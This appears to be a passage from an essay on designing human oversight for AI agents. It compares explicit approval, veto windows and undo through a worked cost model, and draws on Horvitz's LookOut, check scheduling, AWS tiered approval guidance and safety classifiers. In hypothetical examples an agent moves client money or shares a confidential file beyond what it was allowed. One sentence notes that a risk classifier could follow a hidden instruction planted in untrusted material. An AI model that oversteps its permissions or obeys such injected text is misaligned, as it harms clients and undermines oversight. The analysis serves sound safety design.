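Undoing an action doesn't change the fact that it exposed people to a risk they never agreed to. Suppose a consultant's agent moves $5,000 from one client's account to cover another client's bill, then moves it back the next day. The first client has the same balance as before, but spent a day exposed to a risk they hadn't accepted. The consultant's approval wouldn't have made the transfer right, because the money wasn't hers, but asking her first would have given someone with a duty to the client a chance to refuse.

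Some objectionable actions leave nothing to undo. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, although reading a file doesn't change it. They may think such access is wrong in itself, but some interviewees worried about where their data would go, and a leak would cause irreversible harm.

### Leaving the result in place

If the consultant sees that the agent has shared the wrong file and does nothing, she has again allowed harm by omission, but unlike with a missed veto, she can now see what the agent did. She might feel responsible both for the agent's decision to share the file and for her own decision to leave the link open.

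With undo, a user probably feels less responsible for the initial harm than if she had explicitly approved the agent's action. She may feel much more responsible for harm she leaves in place after discovering it. Like a smoker who wakes, sees his mattress smouldering and leaves it, she knows about the harm and can reduce it. She also can't tell herself that the agent might have been right.

The pinball and drone experiments suggest that people feel more responsible when they act than when they do nothing, and when they know more about what is happening. A consultant who sees the harm and does not undo it might therefore feel more responsible than one who never saw the veto notice, but it is unclear whether she would feel more responsible than one who had approved the email. Neither experiment let people reverse a harmful result, so this is an inference.

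A user who never opens the agent's report has no more evidence of harm than someone who missed a veto notice. A fair experiment would therefore need to separate people who saw the result from those who didn't. Researchers could give both groups an easy way to reverse the harm, then ask how responsible they felt for what the agent did and for leaving it in place.

This question can't be answered from the research on reversible decisions, which measured satisfaction rather than responsibility. Gilbert and Ebert asked people how much they liked a print or a poster, and nobody else was worse off whichever one they kept. A consultant could be delighted with a contract that her agent won by misleading a client and still feel responsible for the deception, or she could hate the agent's choice of hotel without thinking she had done anything wrong.

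Regret is a little closer to responsibility, but the findings on it support opposite predictions. The consultant may feel more responsible the longer she leaves the link active, because the chance to withdraw it keeps the leak on her mind. Or that chance may let her think of the agent's decision as provisional, so that she doesn't feel responsible until the client has opened the file.

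## The three designs compared on one example

Asking first, leaving time to object and acting at once all have drawbacks, which a simple model makes easier to compare. Suppose the consultant's agent shares files with clients through links that she can withdraw. The table defines the model's quantities and gives each an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that an action is harmful | 1% |
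| *L* | Loss from a harmful action | $500 |
| *q* | Chance that she stops a harmful action if she reviews it | 80% |
| *c* | Cost of her time for one review | $0.50 |
| *w* | Cost of waiting for her approval | $0 |
| *a* | Chance that she looks during a veto window | 30% |
| *d* | Chance that she discovers harm in time to undo it | 60% |
| *r* | Fraction of the loss that undoing recovers | 90% |

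The $0.50 pays for 30 seconds of her time at $60 an hour. The 30% is roughly her chance of looking during a ten-minute window if she checks her phone at random moments, about once every half-hour on average. The expected cost per action is:

- explicit approval: *pL*(1 − *q*) + *c* + *w*
- veto window: *pL*(1 − *aq*) + *ac*
- undo: *pL*(1 − *dr*)

With no check, the average action would cost *pL*, or $5. Approval prevents 80% of that harm, which leaves $1, and her time adds $0.50, for a total of $1.50. With a veto window, she looks at 30% of the notices and stops 80% of the harmful actions she looks at, so she stops 24% of all harmful actions. That leaves $3.80 of harm, and her time adds $0.15, for a total of $3.95. Undo recovers 54% of the loss, which leaves a cost of $2.30.

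### Waiting, careless reviews and higher stakes

Approval is the cheapest design here partly because waiting is free. If waiting cost more than $0.80 per action, approval would cost more than undo, and above $2.45 it would also cost more than the veto window. If one file in ten were urgent and delaying an urgent file cost $10, waiting would cost $1 on average, and undo would be the cheapest design.

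Approval also needs a careful reviewer. Suppose the consultant spends ten seconds on each request, which costs $0.17, and stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's trial.

| Design | Careful review | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | $1.50 | $4.49 |
| Veto window | $3.95 | $4.85 |
| Undo | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| No check | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Undo now costs about half as much as approval. But someone who misses most harmful actions beforehand may also miss them afterwards. If her chance of discovering harm fell from 60% to about 10%, in proportion to the fall in her catch rate, undo would cost $4.54 and approval would be slightly cheaper again. Undo therefore helps a careless overseer mainly if something else alerts her, such as a client who hasn't opened the file but reports that the link looks odd.

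The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach. At that rate, approval would cost $2.52 with 30-second reviews and $2.19 with ten-second ones, so the choice between approval and undo would depend on how long the consultant takes for each review.

It may seem obvious that an agent should ask first when the stakes are high, but this isn't always true. Approval is cheaper than undo when:

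*pL*(*q* − *dr*) > *c* + *w*

If review stops a larger share of the harm than undo recovers, approval is better once the possible loss is large enough. With careful reviews and a waiting cost of $2, that point is a possible loss of about $960. If undo recovers more than review stops, undo is better however large the loss is. Undo recovers almost nothing after an attachment is emailed, so even careless approval is better when the possible loss is large enough. Careless approval would still let through 86% of the harm, which is a good reason not to let the agent send such attachments at all.

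### Why the veto window comes out in the middle

The veto window's cost is a weighted average of two other costs. When the consultant looks, she does what she would have done under approval. When she doesn't look, the action goes ahead as if nobody were checking. If waiting is free:

veto window = *a* × (cost of approval) + (1 − *a*) × (cost of no check)

An average can't be lower than both the numbers it comes from. The consultant should review every action if reviews are worthwhile, and none otherwise. So under these assumptions, a veto window is never the single best choice, however long it is.

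This changes when waiting has a cost. A veto window can then beat approval if a review is worth having but not worth waiting for. With the values in the first table, that requires a waiting cost of more than $2.45. The window also has to beat undo, which it does only if undo recovers less than 21% of the loss. A veto window therefore makes the most sense for urgent actions that are hard to reverse.

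The veto window could also cost less than approval if the consultant looked mainly at the notices about harmful actions. If she looked at 90% of those and only 10% of the harmless ones, the veto window would cost $1.45, slightly less than approval. But approval would also become cheaper if she could dismiss most harmless requests at a glance, so this advantage isn't unique to the veto window.

Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners watch agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they are. But they can respond only to risks they recognise. The notice about the project figures looks routine, so the consultant would probably decide she can ignore it.

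### What the model leaves out

Reviewers also stop harmless actions. People in Yan's approval group refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. If the consultant did the same and each mistaken refusal cost $10, approval would cost another $0.59 per action. That would bring its total to $2.09, still less than undo.

The model understates the cost of undo because it leaves out the cost of discovering harm. If she spent 30 seconds reading a report of every action, undo would cost $2.80. Spending half an hour repairing each harmful action she discovers would add $0.18 on average.

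Even veto notices that the consultant doesn't read have a cost, because they can interrupt her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the cost of interrupting someone from the cost of their answer, and adds the cost of delay. If each notice or request cost her $0.10 in lost concentration, approval and the veto window would both cost $0.10 more per action, whether or not she looked.

The model also treats mistakes as independent, but an agent that misunderstands which figures clients may see could share the wrong file with ten of them. Catching one mistake is then worth more than $500, because it gives the consultant a reason to pause the agent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models incidents that come in bursts. In one set of its simulations, when the fixed cost of human control was raised from 0.75 to 1.25 units, people were in control less of the time and incidents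 rose from about five to about six.

Some harm comes from a combination of actions that would each be acceptable alone. It may be fine to copy client data into a working folder or to share that folder with a contractor, but doing both could leak the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link a request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. A model with one value of *p* for each action can't represent this combined harm.

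Finally, the formulas add up costs that fall on different people. The consultant spends the time, but her clients bear most of the loss. Suppose she bears only a tenth of it, through lost business. A careful review then saves her $0.40 on average but takes $0.50 of her time, so if she cared only about her own costs, she would click without reading. Feeling responsible for her clients' losses could make her read anyway. The model takes her catch rate as given, so we can't use it to work out which design would make her feel more responsible or how much harm that feeling would prevent.

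### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking and doing nothing

Software designers faced a similar choice long before AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read people's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from each message's text how likely the user was to want an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected utility.

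The table gives an invented utility, from 0 to 1, for each possible outcome.

| What the software does | The user wants the appointment | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Acts | 1 | 0 |

If *g* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, asking has an expected utility of 0.9*g* + 0.8(1 − *g*), and acting has an expected utility of *g*. The two are equal when *g* is about 89%. Asking and doing nothing have equal expected utility when *g* is 25%. The software should therefore do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 89%, and act above 89%.

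Undo fits easily into Horvitz's rule, although he didn't treat it as a separate option. If the user can quickly delete an unwanted appointment, acting wrongly is less bad. Raising the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for acting from 89% to 75%.

The thresholds for the consultant's agent are much higher because a leak costs a thousand times as much as a review. With careful reviews, no waiting cost and no undo, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.875% sure that the action is harmless. With undo, the threshold falls to about 99.6%.

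LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long message, to give the user time to read it. It kept its question open for longer when the user seemed likely to want the appointment. If the user ignored the question, LookOut took that as a no, apologised and disappeared without acting.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to modern agents. Before asking a question, the agent estimates how much the possible answers would improve its decision and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks only if the result is positive. In tests with guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

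The weakness of this approach for preventing leaks is that the agent's own language model supplies the probabilities. If the agent is certain it has the right spreadsheet, it expects to learn nothing from the consultant's answer and doesn't ask. A fixed rule that it must ask before sending any file outside the company would still work when the agent is confident but wrong.

### When to check during a long job

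Most jobs take several steps, so a developer also has to decide when the agent should stop for a check. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated the later steps.

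Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that adds the time a check takes to the expected time for finding a mistake, correcting it and repeating the work. Their program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

They tested these schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people preferred them. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

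Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so extra checks would probably save less time with a more reliable agent. The formula also accounted only for time. The consultant's agent can find a file, write a note and send both in under a minute, so little work would be lost if she checked only at the end, but by then her client would have the confidential sheet. Checks save time when they are placed where a mistake would cause a lot of repeated work, but preventing a leak requires a check just before the agent sends the file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

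### Sorting actions into tiers

In practice, companies often sort actions into tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent takes them by itself. "Notify" actions carry medium risk, and the agent takes them but notifies the operator. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit approval. The notify tier is a veto window only if the developer also gives the operator time to stop the action.

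The cost model supports using different designs for different actions. The next table uses the earlier values for *p*, *q*, *c* and *a* and invented values for the rest. The flight is non-refundable, and its price will rise by $10 after the ten-minute window closes but before the consultant leaves her meeting.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Undo recovers | Waiting | Approval | Veto window | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
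| Edit her own draft | $50 | 90% | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.53 | **$0.05** |
| Email an attachment | $500 | 0% | $0 | **$1.50** | $3.95 | $5.00 |
| Book the flight | $500 | 0% | $10 | $11.50 | **$3.95** | $5.00 |

Each design is the cheapest for one of the actions. Using the cheapest design for each action would cost $5.50 in total, compared with $8.43 for using a veto window for every action, $10.05 for always using undo and $13.80 for always using approval.

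These savings depend on putting each action in the right tier. If the agent treated the attachment like a draft, the expected cost would rise from $1.50 to $5. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting actions by fixed rules. An AI model that sorted them after reading the same untrusted material as the agent could follow a hidden instruction to mark an action as low-risk. The guidance puts external communications, deletions and financial transactions under stricter approval, so a developer who followed it would make the agent ask before sending the consultant's email.

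AWS also warns against letting approval requests wait forever. It recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. This doesn't seem to be common practice yet. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs agents, reports that four of the five systems it tested wait indefinitely. It also discusses sending one reminder, which might shorten the wait without answering for the user.

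Tiers may not reduce requests by much. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes to recorded runs of an agent and counted how often it would have asked. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. It did better on attacks, covering all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it would have avoided only one request in the harmless runs. These were benchmark tasks, though, and someone whose agent mostly edits her own files might benefit more.

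### Using more than one design for the same action

A developer can also combine approval with undo. If the consultant approves a shared link and can still withdraw it later, the expected cost is:

*pL*(1 − *q*)(1 − *dr*) + *c* + *w*

This comes to $0.96, compared with $1.50 for approval alone. But the formula assumes that she is as likely to discover mistakes she missed during review as any others. If she missed the second sheet because she didn't know the data was confidential, she probably won't notice the mistake afterwards either. If she undid none of the mistakes she had approved, the cost would still be $1.50. With the careless reviews described earlier, adding approval to undo would reduce the cost only from $2.30 to $2.16.

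One safeguard might weaken another. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers read an agent's approval requests less closely if they also watch the agent and interrupt it when needed. A consultant who knows she can withdraw a link might likewise read less before she approves it.

Having software choose which actions she reviews may be more useful. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and the agent asks only about the flagged actions. If waiting costs $2, this design costs $1.55 per action, while asking about everything costs $3.50 and undo costs $2.30. If the classifier flagged only 30% of harmful actions, as might happen with borderline cases like the spreadsheet, the cost would rise to $3.93. Undo would then be better if the action was reversible.

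*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to combine such checks. Software first blocks actions the agent must never take, then allows those that are clearly low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic's auto mode now has a category of the first kind, for actions its classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

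According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Developers can also make harm less likely before any review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins to permanent changes. The consultant could keep confidential data in folders that the agent can't open. If that cut the chance of a harmful action from 1% to 0.2%, approval would cost $0.70 and undo $0.46, even with careful reviews and no waiting cost. Her agent could then share links without asking first, but she would still have a reason to approve attachments because she can't take them back.
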